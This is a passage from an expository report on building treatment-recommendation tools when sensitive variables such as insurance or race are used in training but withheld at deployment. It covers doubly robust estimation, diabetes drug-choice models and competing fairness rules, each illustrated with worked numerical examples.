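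Below, V stands for the decision factors, and S for the sensitive variables that the analysis uses but the deployed tool does not. Together, V and S must contain every confounder.

### Two questions about each variable

Roth and Simon's two questions, about a variable's influence on past treatment and its measurement in future clinics, sort variables into four types.

| | Future clinics will measure it the same way | Future clinics will not |
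|---|---|---|
| May have influenced past treatment | Age: adjust for it, and the tool may use it | One hospital's own prognosis score: adjust for it, but keep it out of the tool |
| Did not influence past treatment | Gene activity that doctors could not interpret: no need to adjust, but the tool may use it | Study ID number: ignore it |

The software requires users to list the variables that influenced treatment separately from the possible inputs to the rule, so they must consider both before building a rule.

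Any clinic can record insurance, so asking whether future clinics can measure a variable would not exclude it. Developers also need to ask whether the variable is an allowed decision factor. Roth and Simon seem to have done this in their example without saying so. They used data on 94,140 women from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, to build a rule for recommending hormone therapy after menopause. They adjusted for ethnicity, family income, education and how each woman had heard about the study, but classified all four as unavailable to future clinics. The rule could use 31 other characteristics that the women had reported. A clinic could easily ask about ethnicity or education, so availability is an odd reason for excluding them. Roth and Simon describe the classification as illustrative.

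The resulting rule was not useful. It recommended hormone therapy to about 18% of women. The therapy appeared to reduce these women's ten-year risk of breast cancer by 1.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 6.8-point reduction to a 2.7-point increase. Roth and Simon concluded that they would not recommend the therapy to anyone for this purpose. Sorting the variables correctly makes an estimate more trustworthy, but the estimate can still be small or imprecise.

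### What the tool should estimate

A tool that knows only V should estimate the average treatment effect among all patients who share those decision factors:

τ(v) = E[τ(V, S) | V = v]

Here τ(V, S) is the effect for patients with particular values of V and S. The formula averages it over the values of S that occur among patients with V = v. In the earlier example, a drug that needs monthly blood tests raises the chance of recovery by 10 points for insured patients and 2 points for uninsured patients. Suppose neighbourhood is the only decision factor, and 80% of patients in the richer neighbourhood are insured, compared with 20% in the poorer one. Then τ(v) is 8.4 points in the richer neighbourhood (80% of 10 plus 20% of 2) and 3.6 points in the poorer one.

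A developer who trains on V alone estimates something else:

E[Y | T = 1, V = v] − E[Y | T = 0, V = v]

The first term averages over the values of S among treated patients, and the second averages over the values among untreated patients. Either group may differ from the full group of patients with V = v.

This mismatch is why comparing patients within neighbourhoods made the harmful drug in the earlier example look helpful. In the richer neighbourhood, 73% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 65% of those who didn't, so the drug appeared to raise the recovery rate by 8 points. But 69% would recover if everyone there took the drug, compared with 74% if nobody did, so it actually lowers the rate by 5 points.

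A developer cannot fix this by guessing the missing insurance field from neighbourhood and other decision factors. Coston and colleagues point out that a guess calculated from those factors (V) gives a model no information beyond V.

### The doubly robust regression

The following procedure estimates τ(v), the difference in outcome between two treatments. Coston and colleagues use a version that predicts the outcome under one treatment at a time.

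1. Divide the past patients at random into three parts.
2. Using the first part, train two outcome models, f₁(V, S) for treated patients and f₀(V, S) for untreated patients.
3. Using the second part, train a model of the propensity score, e(V, S).
4. For each patient in the third part, calculate

   φ = f₁ − f₀ + (T − e)(Y − f_T) / (e(1 − e))

   where f_T is the predicted outcome under the treatment that the patient actually received.
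5. Train a model to predict φ from V alone.
6. Repeat with the three parts in different roles, and average the resulting models.
7. Deploy the averaged model, which recommends treatment when its estimate is positive.

The split matters because a flexible model partly memorises the patients it was trained on. If the outcome models had been trained on a patient's outcome, Y − f_T would be too small and the correction in step 4 would not work properly.

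The last part of φ corrects the outcome models' estimate, f₁ − f₀, using the gap between the patient's actual and predicted outcomes. Dividing by e(1 − e) gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them. φ is the same quantity that the text-based method described earlier calculates from full hospital records, but written more compactly.

The table gives the values of φ for the harmful drug, in percentage points, when the models are correct.

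| | Patients | φ if the patient recovered | φ if not | Average φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, treated | 80 | 26 | −99 | −5 |
| Insured, untreated | 20 | −105 | 395 | −5 |
| Uninsured, treated | 20 | 270 | −230 | −5 |
| Uninsured, untreated | 80 | −68 | 58 | −5 |

A single patient's φ is useless as an estimate of the drug's effect on that patient, since no drug can change the chance of recovery by 395 percentage points. The average of φ is correct, however, and the regression in step 5 computes it. Every past patient, treated or not, contributes one value of φ, so the regression counts insured and uninsured patients in the proportions in which they occur at each value of V, which training on V alone does not do.

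### Why one of the two models can be wrong

Suppose the outcome models ignore insurance. They predict recovery rates of 69% with treatment and 56% without it, so f₁ − f₀ is +13 points for everyone. If the propensity scores are correct, the correction averages −18 points and the final estimate is −5 points, as it should be.

If the outcome models are correct but the developer wrongly assumes that everyone had a 50% chance of treatment, actual outcomes differ from the predictions only by chance. The corrections therefore average zero whatever their weights, and the estimate is again minus 5. If both mistakes occur, nothing corrects the outcome models and the estimate is plus 13.

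In practice, both models will be slightly wrong. For outcomes with treatment, the average error that remains in φ is

(estimated f₁ − true f₁) × (estimated e − true e) / estimated e

If the outcome model is 10 points too high and the estimated propensity score is 50% when the true score is 40%, the remaining error is 2 points. Using the outcome model alone would leave an error of 10 points. A similar formula applies to outcomes without treatment.

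This protection does not cover a confounder that is missing from both models. It also requires overlap within every combination of V and S. If uninsured patients had a 2% chance of treatment, the correction would multiply the prediction error for each treated uninsured patient by 50, and a few such patients could largely determine the result. By default, Roth and Simon's software replaces propensity scores below 5% with 5%, which limits the multiplier to 20 but introduces some bias.

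There are two simpler procedures. The "plug-in" method skips the correction and trains the final model to predict f₁ − f₀ from V. It estimates the right quantity, but inherits all the errors of the outcome models. Roth and Simon's method instead trains separate models on treated and untreated patients, using only V as inputs, and gives each patient the weight

P(T = t | V) / P(T = t | V, S)

where t is the treatment that the patient received. In the example of the harmful drug, with no other decision factors, each treated uninsured patient counts as 2.5 patients and each treated insured patient as 0.625. The weights make the two groups of treated patients equally important, as they are in the whole population. This method depends on accurate propensity scores and has no outcome model to fall back on.

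### How well these methods work

Roth and Simon tested their weights in a simulation in which the treatment helped only patients with a high value of one decision factor. A withheld variable affected the outcome and changed the chance of treatment from 75% to 25%. The best possible rule would have given 57.4% of patients a good outcome, compared with 54.3% if nobody received the treatment. The table gives the percentage of good outcomes under the learned rules.

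| Past patients used for training | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weights | 54.3 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Without weights | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 54.9 |

With 1,000 patients, the weighted rule was close to the best possible. The unweighted rule got slightly worse as the data increased, because its estimates settled more closely around the wrong answer. With only 50 patients, however, the unweighted rule did better than the weighted one. Weights make estimates noisier, so a small hospital could lose more from the noise than it gains by removing the bias.

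Coston and colleagues compared the standard practice of training on V alone with the plug-in and doubly robust methods. They simulated data with 500 variables, 400 of which the final model could use. They also used records of more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether a family would be offered services if the agency investigated. For this task, the final model could use administrative records, but not race or the caller's allegations. The table reports mean squared error, so lower is better.

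| | Standard practice | Plug-in | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, suitable final model | 16.6 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Simulation, final model too simple | 35.5 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| Child-welfare records | 0.290 | 0.249 | 0.248 |

On the child-welfare records, the doubly robust method reduced the error by about 14%. This supports using withheld variables in training, but it provides little evidence about race in particular, because the team withheld race and the allegations together. Call workers rely on the allegations when deciding whether to investigate, so the allegations could account for most of the improvement. The team also had to estimate the error from the same kind of records, assuming that race, the allegations and the administrative data included every confounder.

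The first stage can be as complicated as necessary, because doctors never see it, and the final model can still be simple enough to read. But if benefit depends on V in a way that a hospital's short scoring sheet cannot represent, the estimates will be poor even if the first stage adjusts carefully. In the simulation with a too-simple final model, this problem added far more error than choosing standard practice over the doubly robust method did.

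When the team used random forests, which combine many decision trees, standard practice was the most accurate at low levels of confounding because it needs only one stage of estimation. In a later article about the method, Coston and colleagues recommend building all three versions and comparing their estimated errors. This is sensible, although a developer needs the withheld variables to make the comparison.

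### Prediction intervals when confounders are missing

Outcomes vary among similar patients, and an average effect does not show by how much. A 90% prediction interval gives a range that should contain the outcome for nine patients in ten. Conformal prediction is one way to construct this interval, using the model's past errors to set the width. In the simplest version, a developer trains a model on some patients, measures its errors on others, and finds the size that 90% of the errors do not exceed. The interval extends by that amount on either side of each new prediction.

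Runtime confounding disrupts this calculation because a developer can measure the error for a treatment only among patients who received it. If most of them were insured, the interval may have the wrong width for the whole population. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, extended the two-stage approach to address this problem. They weight each error by the inverse of the patient's probability of treatment, given V and S. A second weight makes the training patients resemble, in terms of V, the patients on whom doctors will use the tool. Their main method combines these weights with models of the errors, so it can tolerate some mistakes in either.

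The team tested 90% intervals on simulated patients, withholding 5, 10 or 15 confounders. A comparable method that ignored the withheld confounders produced intervals with the wrong coverage at every sample size, and the error grew as more confounders were withheld. Coverage was too high for one type of interval and too low for the other, so widening every interval would not fix the problem. The main method and the weights alone both came close to 90% coverage. In partly simulated data from an education study, the main method's coverage was slightly off, while the weights alone did well.

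The 90% is an average over all patients. If 80% of patients are insured, a tool could reach it with intervals that contain the outcome for 95% of insured patients but only 70% of uninsured ones. Developers who have insurance data for past patients can check the two groups separately before deploying the tool.

### Choosing a drug for type 2 diabetes

When metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, no longer controls a patient's blood glucose, British doctors can choose from several others. Researchers led from the University of Exeter have used British general practice records to build a series of models for this choice. The models predict HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. Lower is better, and the researchers treat a difference of about 3 mmol/mol (called "points" below) as clinically important.

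The most recent model compares five drug classes and has a public online calculator. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) lists its nine inputs: age, sex, body mass index, years since diagnosis, current HbA1c, and measures of kidney function, liver function, HDL cholesterol and total cholesterol. They exclude ethnicity and deprivation. According to Diabetes on the Net, a website for clinicians, the study treated ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, smoking and the number of other diabetes drugs as factors that affect a patient's glucose whichever drug they take.

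This separates the variables differently from the two-stage procedure. In the small model used earlier, it means assuming that ethnicity has an effect of its own (c is not zero) but does not change a drug's benefit (d is zero). Ethnicity then cancels out when the tool subtracts one drug's prediction from another's. The two-stage procedure doesn't need that assumption, because it averages over any differences in benefit.

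A tool can lack sensitive inputs for purely statistical reasons, as an earlier model in the series shows. The model compares SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys remove glucose in urine, with GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone. In *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, Cardoso, Young and colleagues (2024) started with a long list of possible inputs and kept those most useful for prediction, dropping ethnicity and deprivation. If these two had predicted response more strongly, the calculator would presumably have asked for them, as it does for sex.

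Selecting inputs in this way could also have removed a confounder. White patients made up 86% of those who started a GLP-1 drug but 76% of those who started an SGLT2 inhibitor, so ethnicity was related to treatment. The researchers estimated a propensity score to account for such differences, but their selection method dropped the score too. They then refitted the model with all the original variables, and separately with the propensity score, and got similar predictions. These checks are good evidence that dropping ethnicity and deprivation did little harm here, and without them there would have been no reason to be confident of that.

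### Testing a diabetes model across ethnic groups

The Exeter group's first model in this series compares SGLT2 inhibitors with DPP4 inhibitors, which prolong the action of the body's own gut hormones. Its five inputs are age, body mass index, current HbA1c, and measures of kidney and liver function. The patients in the original data were mostly White, so *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitor therapies* (Güdemann, Young and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 145,556 new courses of treatment from 960 other practices.

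For each ethnic group, they compared predicted and actual HbA1c after about six months, and shifted the predictions for a drug up or down if those predictions were wrong on average. They then divided patients into ten bands by the predicted difference between the drugs and, within each band, compared patients who had received different drugs, adjusting for clinical characteristics. The table gives the main results in points of HbA1c.

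| | White | South Asian | Black | Mixed or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses of treatment | 114,287 | 20,969 | 6,663 | 3,637 |
| Correction for DPP4 inhibitors | −1.6 | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Correction for SGLT2 inhibitors | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors, after correction | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The corrected predictions matched the adjusted comparisons well in all four groups, except that the model understated the benefit of SGLT2 inhibitors for the South Asian patients who stood to gain most from them. The figures for Black patients are the least certain. The published confidence interval for their average advantage is 0.5 to 1.7, but it seems to be missing a minus sign, because the estimate of 0.6 lies halfway between −0.5 and 1.7. If so, the two drugs may be equally good for Black patients on average.

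The model's five inputs did not need different weights in different groups. Kidney function, for example, seems to affect the choice of drug in the same way for everyone. But the corrections depend on ethnicity. They reduce the predicted advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors by 0.7 points for a White patient (1.6 minus 0.9) and 3.0 points for a Black patient, so two such patients with identical test results would get predictions that differ by 2.3 points. If the model predicted a 1-point advantage for an SGLT2 inhibitor in the White patient, it would predict a 1.3-point advantage for a DPP4 inhibitor in the Black patient.

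The model now requires each patient's ethnicity, which it did not use before. Güdemann and colleagues describe the approach as equitable because it is accurate for every group. Someone who thinks that ethnicity should never affect a prescription would disagree, and could instead apply the same correction to everyone. If the ethnic mix were the same at every combination of test results, that correction would reduce the predicted advantage of SGLT2 inhibitors by about 1.1 points. The tool would then understate the advantage by 0.4 points for White patients, and overstate it by 1.5 points for South Asian patients and 1.9 points for Black patients.

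These errors mostly affect the smaller groups, but all are below the 3 points that the researchers consider important. They would change the recommendation only when the drugs lower a patient's glucose about equally well. A doctor could reasonably decide these cases on other grounds, such as weight loss, which was greater on SGLT2 inhibitors in every group.

The result also casts some doubt on the five-drug model's assumption that ethnicity does not change a drug's benefit. DPP4 inhibitors are one of the five drug classes it covers, and nobody has yet tested the model separately by ethnic group.

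Deprivation seems to matter less. When Güdemann and colleagues added it to their comparison of the two drugs, the predictions were about as accurate in each ethnic group as before. To them, this suggests that the ethnic differences reflect physiology more than health inequality. Trials that found a stronger response to DPP4 inhibitors in Asian patients support this interpretation. However, an area's deprivation is a crude measure of one patient's circumstances, so the check cannot rule out a social explanation.

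None of this establishes that patients do better when doctors use the models. In the practice records, patients whose drug matched the five-drug model's advice had HbA1c about 5 points lower than patients whose drug did not. In clinical trials, the difference was about 2 points. Mori and colleagues, who include two of the model's developers, attribute the smaller difference to the trial participants' lower starting levels, though unmeasured confounding in the records could also contribute to the gap. They suggest a randomized trial in which only some healthcare providers use the model.

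### What the method needs and what it cannot fix

Hospitals must keep collecting sensitive data to use this method. A hospital that stops recording race or income to avoid bias can no longer adjust for them. Developers need the data again when they evaluate the finished tool, because past patients whose treatment matched its advice may differ from other patients in income or insurance. The live tool does not need the sensitive data, so a hospital could keep them in a separate research database.

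The estimates also depend on how S is distributed among patients with the same V. In the example of the drug that needs blood tests, τ(v) was 8.4 points in the richer neighbourhood because 80% of patients there were insured. In a similar neighbourhood of another city where only half are insured, τ(v) would be 6 points, so the tool would overstate the benefit even if the drug and the doctors were the same. Barnatchez and colleagues state the assumption the tool needs: given V, outcomes under each treatment must not differ between the training population and the population where doctors use the tool. Nobody can test this until outcomes from the new population are available. A change in insurance law could violate the assumption even at the original hospital.

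Adjustment also cannot correct outcomes that are recorded less accurately for some groups, such as readmissions that a hospital misses more often among uninsured patients. In Coston and colleagues' parole example, their method could account for the influence of race on past parole decisions, but a model that predicts arrests will still be biased if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct.

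Finally, V can still be a proxy for S. In the earlier example, the alternative to the drug with blood tests added 4 points for everyone. A tool that uses only the neighbourhood will recommend the drug with blood tests in the richer neighbourhood, where it adds 8.4 points, and the alternative in the poorer one, where the drug with blood tests adds only 3.6. The advice differs only because of insurance, even though the estimates are correct and the tool has no insurance field. Developers therefore have to justify each decision factor separately, instead of allowing every variable that is not on a list of sensitive ones.

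Removing neighbourhood as well would give every patient the same estimate. With half of all patients insured, the drug with blood tests would add 6 points on average, and the tool would recommend it to everyone. Uninsured patients would then gain 2 points instead of the 4 they could have gained from the other drug.

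## Choosing a rule when the benefit differs by the withheld variable

If a treatment helps insured patients and harms uninsured ones, a tool that is not allowed to use insurance status will give some patients the wrong advice, however accurate its estimates are. The developer's choice of rule determines which patients those are.

Suppose a drug works well only with close monitoring, which uninsured patients often miss. It raises the recovery rate from 70% to 80% among 100 insured patients but lowers it from 50% to 46% among 100 uninsured patients. The analysis has adjusted for every confounder, so these figures are correct. The tool bases its recommendation only on whether the patient has a specialist referral on file. Of the 100 patients with a referral, 80 are insured, compared with 20 of the 100 without one. Among patients with the same insurance status, a referral does not change the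 drug's effect.

If nobody takes the drug, 120 of the 200 patients recover. The table shows how each rule changes that number.

| Rule | Who gets the drug | Insured | Uninsured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use insurance | The insured | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Average within referral status | Patients with a referral | +8 | −0.8 | +7.2 |
| Average over the whole population | Everyone | +10 | −4 | +6 |
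| Require equal treatment rates | Everyone | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Protect the worse-off group | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using insurance gives the most recoveries. Without it, the tool loses at least 2.8 of them.

### Averaging within referral status

For patients with a referral, the average effect from the two-stage procedure is 80% of 10 plus 20% of −4, or 7.2 points. For patients without one, it is 20% of 10 plus 80% of −4, or −1.2 points. The tool therefore recommends the drug to everyone with a referral and to nobody else.

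No other rule based only on referral would produce more recoveries, and this one weights every patient's recovery equally. But it gives the drug to 80% of insured patients and 20% of uninsured patients, and it does so only because a referral suggests that a patient has insurance.

Insurance companies face the same problem when they set premiums without using a customer's sex or ethnicity. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show where the stand-in enters. In this report's notation, with V for the permitted inputs, S for the withheld variable and Y for the cost of claims, a price that simply ignores S is

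E[Y | V = v] = Σ P(S = s | V = v) × E[Y | V = v, S = s]

where the sum runs over the values of S. The term P(S = s | V = v) is a guess at the customer's withheld characteristic from the permitted ones. Nobody programs the guess. It follows from averaging over the people who share v.

### Averaging over the whole population

A developer can remove the guess by giving every patient the same weights. The estimated effect becomes

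Σ P(S = s) × τ(v, s)

where P(S = s) is the share of the whole population with S = s. Half the patients in the example are insured, so the estimate is half of 10 plus half of −4, or 3 points, with or without a referral. Everyone gets the drug.

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed this approach for models that set prices or decide eligibility. A developer fits the model with the prohibited variables included, then averages them out when making a prediction. Pope and Sydnor applied this to an American system that predicts which unemployed workers will need help, and found that the approach preserved more accuracy than banning contentious inputs such as postcodes.

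Banning every stand-in for a withheld variable is hardly possible. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, quote a research director at Philadelphia's probation department who said that if she removed everything correlated with race, "you couldn't use anything". They propose two alternatives for predicting which defendants can safely be released before trial. One uses race to fit the model but leaves out each defendant's own race when making a prediction. The other, which they call "minorities-as-whites", applies the relationships found among White defendants to everyone. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, these models could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly detained.

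In insurance, Lindholm and colleagues call the population average a "discrimination-free" price. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains that this price combines the full model with a "pricing distribution", the set of weights given to the values of S. The weights need not match the population, and the choice of weights can change who gets treated. If the insured have weight q, the estimated effect of the monitoring drug is 10q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 29%. Counting every patient as insured, as in "minorities-as-whites", gives an estimate of 10 points for all. If a quarter of a hospital's patients are insured, its population average is −0.5 points, and it would give the drug to nobody.

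The weights can also make the result less precise. For patients with a referral, half the weight goes to an estimate that is based on only 20 uninsured people.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) says the method keeps sensitive attributes from influencing a price directly or indirectly. This claim is too strong if the withheld variable affects the permitted ones. Suppose specialists adjusted the dose, so that a referral itself made the drug more effective. Population averaging would rightly keep this difference, and the tool might again recommend the drug only for patients with a referral, most of whom are insured.

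The two kinds of averaging agree if the benefit does not depend on S once V is known, or if S has the same distribution at every value of V. Otherwise, population averaging replaces an accurate estimate for the patients who share v with one based on the whole population's mix of S. A more recent proposal, *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), adjusts the probabilities so that the price is insensitive to the protected variable. In its example, the premium for the riskiest customers was higher than the accurate price for either sex.

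Treatment errors do not balance out across patients the way an insurer's overcharges can make up for its undercharges, because a patient harmed by a drug gains nothing when it helps someone else. In the example, the tool first averages within referral status, which stands in for insurance. When it switches to averaging over the population, another 20 insured and 80 uninsured patients get the drug. The insured gain 2 recoveries and the uninsured lose 3.2.

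### Protecting the worse-off group

Tan, Seymour and colleagues (2022), in *RISE*, object to averaging because a good average can hide very bad outcomes for some patients. Their method, like the two-stage procedure, uses the withheld variable in training but not in the deployed tool. For each v, it chooses the treatment t with the largest value of

min over s of E[Y^t | V = v, S = s]

where Y^t is the outcome under treatment t. If the withheld variable is continuous, such as income, the method replaces the minimum with a low quantile, usually the 25th percentile.

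In the monitoring example, the uninsured are the worse-off group with or without the drug. Their recovery rate is 46% with it and 50% without it, so under RISE nobody gets it. The 10 extra recoveries the drug would have produced among the insured do not affect the decision. If the drug had raised the uninsured's recovery rate by 1 point and lowered the insured's by 10, everyone would have been treated under RISE, because the uninsured's rate would have risen from 50% to 51%.

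Minimizing the largest avoidable loss to any patient would lead to different advice. Each uninsured patient loses 4 points if everyone gets the drug, and each insured patient loses 10 if no one does, so the recommendation would be to treat everyone. "Protecting the vulnerable" can therefore lead to opposite recommendations, depending on whether the developer considers patients' final outcomes or their avoidable losses.

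Tan and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented example. The table gives the expected outcomes for four equally common types of patient, and larger numbers are better.

| | Low V, S = 0 | Low V, S = 1 | High V, S = 0 | High V, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 11 | 13 | 5 | 27 |
| Treatment B | 30 | 0 | 15 | 13 |

Averaging assigns B when V is low and A when V is high. RISE does the reverse, which lowers the overall average outcome from 15.5 to 13 but raises the average among the vulnerable patients (those with outcomes of 0 and 5 under averaging) from 2.5 to 14. The average for the other half of the patients falls from 28.5 to 12, leaving them worse off than the vulnerable patients.

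This happens because "vulnerable" here means the patients who would do worst under the option that RISE rejects. These patients can have S = 0 at one value of V and S = 1 at another, and they need not be poor or belong to a minority.

The team also tested RISE on three real datasets. The first covered 185 people in a job-training programme and 260 in a comparison group, and the withheld variable was age. The second came from a trial comparing two drug combinations in 1,046 people with HIV, and the withheld variable was their initial count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The third covered 6,539 patients with sepsis, for whom the tool had to recommend whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure. Their lactate level and a score for organ failure were withheld because doctors often have to decide before these are available. The table compares RISE with a rule that averages over the withheld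 variable.

| | Everyone, averaging | Everyone, RISE | Vulnerable, averaging | Vulnerable, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training (log of earnings) | 6.37 | 6.42 | 6.37 | 6.42 |
| HIV (CD4 cells, another immune cell) | 355.9 | 351.8 | 359.1 | 363.1 |
| Sepsis (estimated survival) | 96.6% | 97.2% | 90.8% | 92.3% |

Vulnerable people did slightly better under RISE in all three rows, though the difference in the job-training data is within the margin of error. Averaging should by definition produce the best overall average, so RISE's higher overall average in two of the rows must come from errors in fitting or evaluating the rules. In the sepsis data, another averaging method did better overall, with 98.4% survival, but only 87.5% of vulnerable people survived under it.

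These results provide little evidence about race, income or insurance, because none of the three tests withheld any of them and all three rules could use race as an input. RISE seems better suited to a missing laboratory result, where a doctor may reasonably want to avoid the worst case until the result arrives. A withheld insurance status would not be filled in later in the same way, so insured patients would go without the drug permanently.

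### Requiring equal treatment rates

Demographic parity requires a tool to recommend treatment equally often in each group. Suppose the tool recommends treatment for a share p of patients with a referral and a share q of those without. It then recommends treatment for 0.8p + 0.2q of the insured and 0.2p + 0.8q of the uninsured. These are equal only if p = q, so the tool must treat everyone, treat nobody, or select patients by a lottery with equal chances. Treating everyone gives the most total recoveries of these options, at +6.

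A tool that can see insurance has more freedom. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, derive the rule that gains the most while treating two groups equally often. It recommends treatment when

τ(v, s) − ω × ψ(s) > 0

where ψ(s) is 1 divided by the share of patients in group 1 for someone in that group, and minus 1 divided by the share in group 0 for someone in that group. The number ω controls the size of the adjustment, and a computer searches for the value that makes the treatment rates equal. In the example, ψ is 2 for the insured and −2 for the uninsured. With ω = 3, the adjusted effects are 10 − 6 = 4 and −4 + 6 = 2, so everyone gets the drug.

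The formula subtracts from one group's estimated benefit and adds to the other's, so the deployed tool needs to know each patient's group. A developer who objects to unequal results may find that acceptable, but one who has promised that insurance will not affect the advice cannot use the formula.

Cui and colleagues also allow a looser requirement, conditional parity, under which treatment rates must be equal only among people who share a "legitimate" feature. If referral is the legitimate feature, the best rule in the example treats everyone with a referral and nobody without one, for a gain of 7.2. Averaging within referral status produced the same rule. Any rule that uses only referral satisfies conditional parity given referral, so whether the standard restricts such a rule depends on whether someone judges referral to be legitimate.

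Developers can also allow a limited difference in treatment rates. In the example, a tool given insurance status could recommend treatment for all the insured and 90% of the uninsured, which would gain 6.4 recoveries instead of 6.

The team tested its rules on data from 7,135 people in Oregon, which in 2008 held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rules determined who should receive Medicaid, and the outcome was how much people owed in medical bills. The two groups were people who had asked for materials in English and people who had not.

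Exact parity reduced debts by an estimated $973 per person, compared with $982 when treatment rates could differ by up to 25 percentage points. Under conditional parity within three income bands, the corresponding estimates were $988 and $993. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test runs. An earlier method, which required the estimated effects to be equally distributed between groups, reduced debts by only $708 per person.

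Parity may have lowered the benefit only slightly here because free insurance reduces most people's medical debts, so extending it to more people rarely does harm. The loss was much larger in one of the team's simulations, where exact conditional parity produced a benefit of 0.199, compared with 0.295 for a rule that allowed a difference of 25 points. The Oregon estimates depend on the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. The lottery was random, but winners still had to apply for Medicaid, and the analysis compared people who received it with people who did not.

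The argument for parity is strongest when a group's lower measured benefit is not real. Cui and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives minority patients lower health scores after treatment than they deserve. Without this bias, the best rule would treat everyone whose value on some clinical measure was above 3. A tool trained on the biased scores would treat minority patients only if their value was above 4.

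Parity removes the difference but does not restore the correct threshold. If a fifth of patients belong to the minority, the best rule with equal treatment rates uses a threshold of 3.2 for everyone, which still treats too few people in both groups. Correcting the scores would be better. In the monitoring example, where the difference in benefit is real, parity would mean giving uninsured patients a drug that harms them on average.

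Parity can also rule out inputs that few people would object to. Lindholm and colleagues describe an insurer whose average claims depend only on one permitted characteristic, so knowing a customer's sex or ethnicity adds no information. A price based on that characteristic seems fair, but it fails the parity test if the characteristic happens to be slightly correlated with ethnicity among the insurer's customers. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could charge the same price and pass. Similarly, a hospital could have to stop considering kidney function because its uninsured patients happened to have weaker kidneys, while another hospital continued to use it.

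### Causal fairness when treatment is scarce

Equal treatment rates ignore why groups differ. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, start from a standard that they call benefit fairness. People who would benefit equally from a treatment must be equally likely to get it, whichever group they belong to:

P(treated | benefit = δ, group 0) = P(treated | benefit = δ, group 1), for every δ

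Their algorithm calculates each person's expected benefit from all the recorded characteristics, including the protected one. If there is enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, it treats those people. In the monitoring example, it would give the drug only to the insured and gain 10 recoveries. This satisfies the standard because no uninsured patient has the same expected benefit as an insured one. If treatment is scarce, the algorithm starts with those who would benefit most and holds a lottery among people at the cut-off, with the same odds in each group.

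Someone might object that the uninsured benefit less only because nobody pays for their monitoring. Plecko and Bareinboim address this objection by dividing the difference in benefit into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through things that membership changes (such as how ill patients are at diagnosis), and differences due to shared causes of membership and benefit. Decision-makers then say which of these they consider unfair.

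Their main example is a hypothetical cancer operation. Patients with more severe disease benefit more, and there is capacity to treat half the patients. Men have more severe disease on average because regular screening leads to earlier diagnosis in women. Treating the most severe cases means operating on 75% of the men and 25% of the women. If clinicians consider this unfair, they can calculate how much each woman would benefit if screening had not led to an earlier diagnosis, and rank patients using that figure. Equal shares of men and women then have the operation. Alternatively, clinicians can use the actual benefits but limit the difference in treatment rates, for example to 20 percentage points.

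Under the example's formulas, treating the most severe cases saves 12.5 lives per 100 patients, limiting the difference in treatment rates between men and women to 20 percentage points saves about 12.2, and treating men and women equally often saves about 11.6. Correcting the difference would also be odd here, because the women need fewer operations as a result of better earlier care.

Plecko and Bareinboim then applied their method to mechanical ventilation, using records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors had ventilated 10.6% of them, and the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for men than for women. Women were less likely than men to be ventilated at every level of estimated benefit. Choosing the same number of patients by estimated benefit reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit reduced it to 0.7 points.

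The estimates adjust only for age, an organ failure score, breathing rate and blood oxygen. Doctors at the bedside would hardly have considered these sufficient. The outcome was the patient's oxygen level in the next three hours, and a difference in survival would have been more convincing.

Ranking patients by a hypothetical benefit is more dangerous when their real expected benefit is negative. Suppose the hospital has only 50 courses of the drug that needs monitoring, and its analysts calculate that uninsured patients would gain 10 points from it if they had insurance. All patients then rank equally, and a lottery gives 25 courses to each group. The insured gain 2.5 recoveries, but the uninsured lose 1 because they still don't get the monitoring. The alternative version, which limits the difference in treatment rates, avoids this harm because it never treats people whose real expected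 benefit is negative.

### When a constraint leaves both groups worse off

An even more basic problem with a lottery for the 50 courses is that insured and uninsured patients would both do better if the hospital gave the courses to 50 randomly chosen patients with a referral. Of those 50, 40 would be insured and 10 uninsured. The insured would gain 4 recoveries instead of 2.5, and the uninsured would lose 0.4 instead of 1. The tool would not need data on anyone's insurance.

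Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that causal definitions of fairness often lead to decisions of this kind. Their example is a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants a diverse class. Some members of its admissions committee care more about diversity than others do. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy with the same budget that every member prefers. For almost every possible population, every policy that satisfies certain causal definitions of fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

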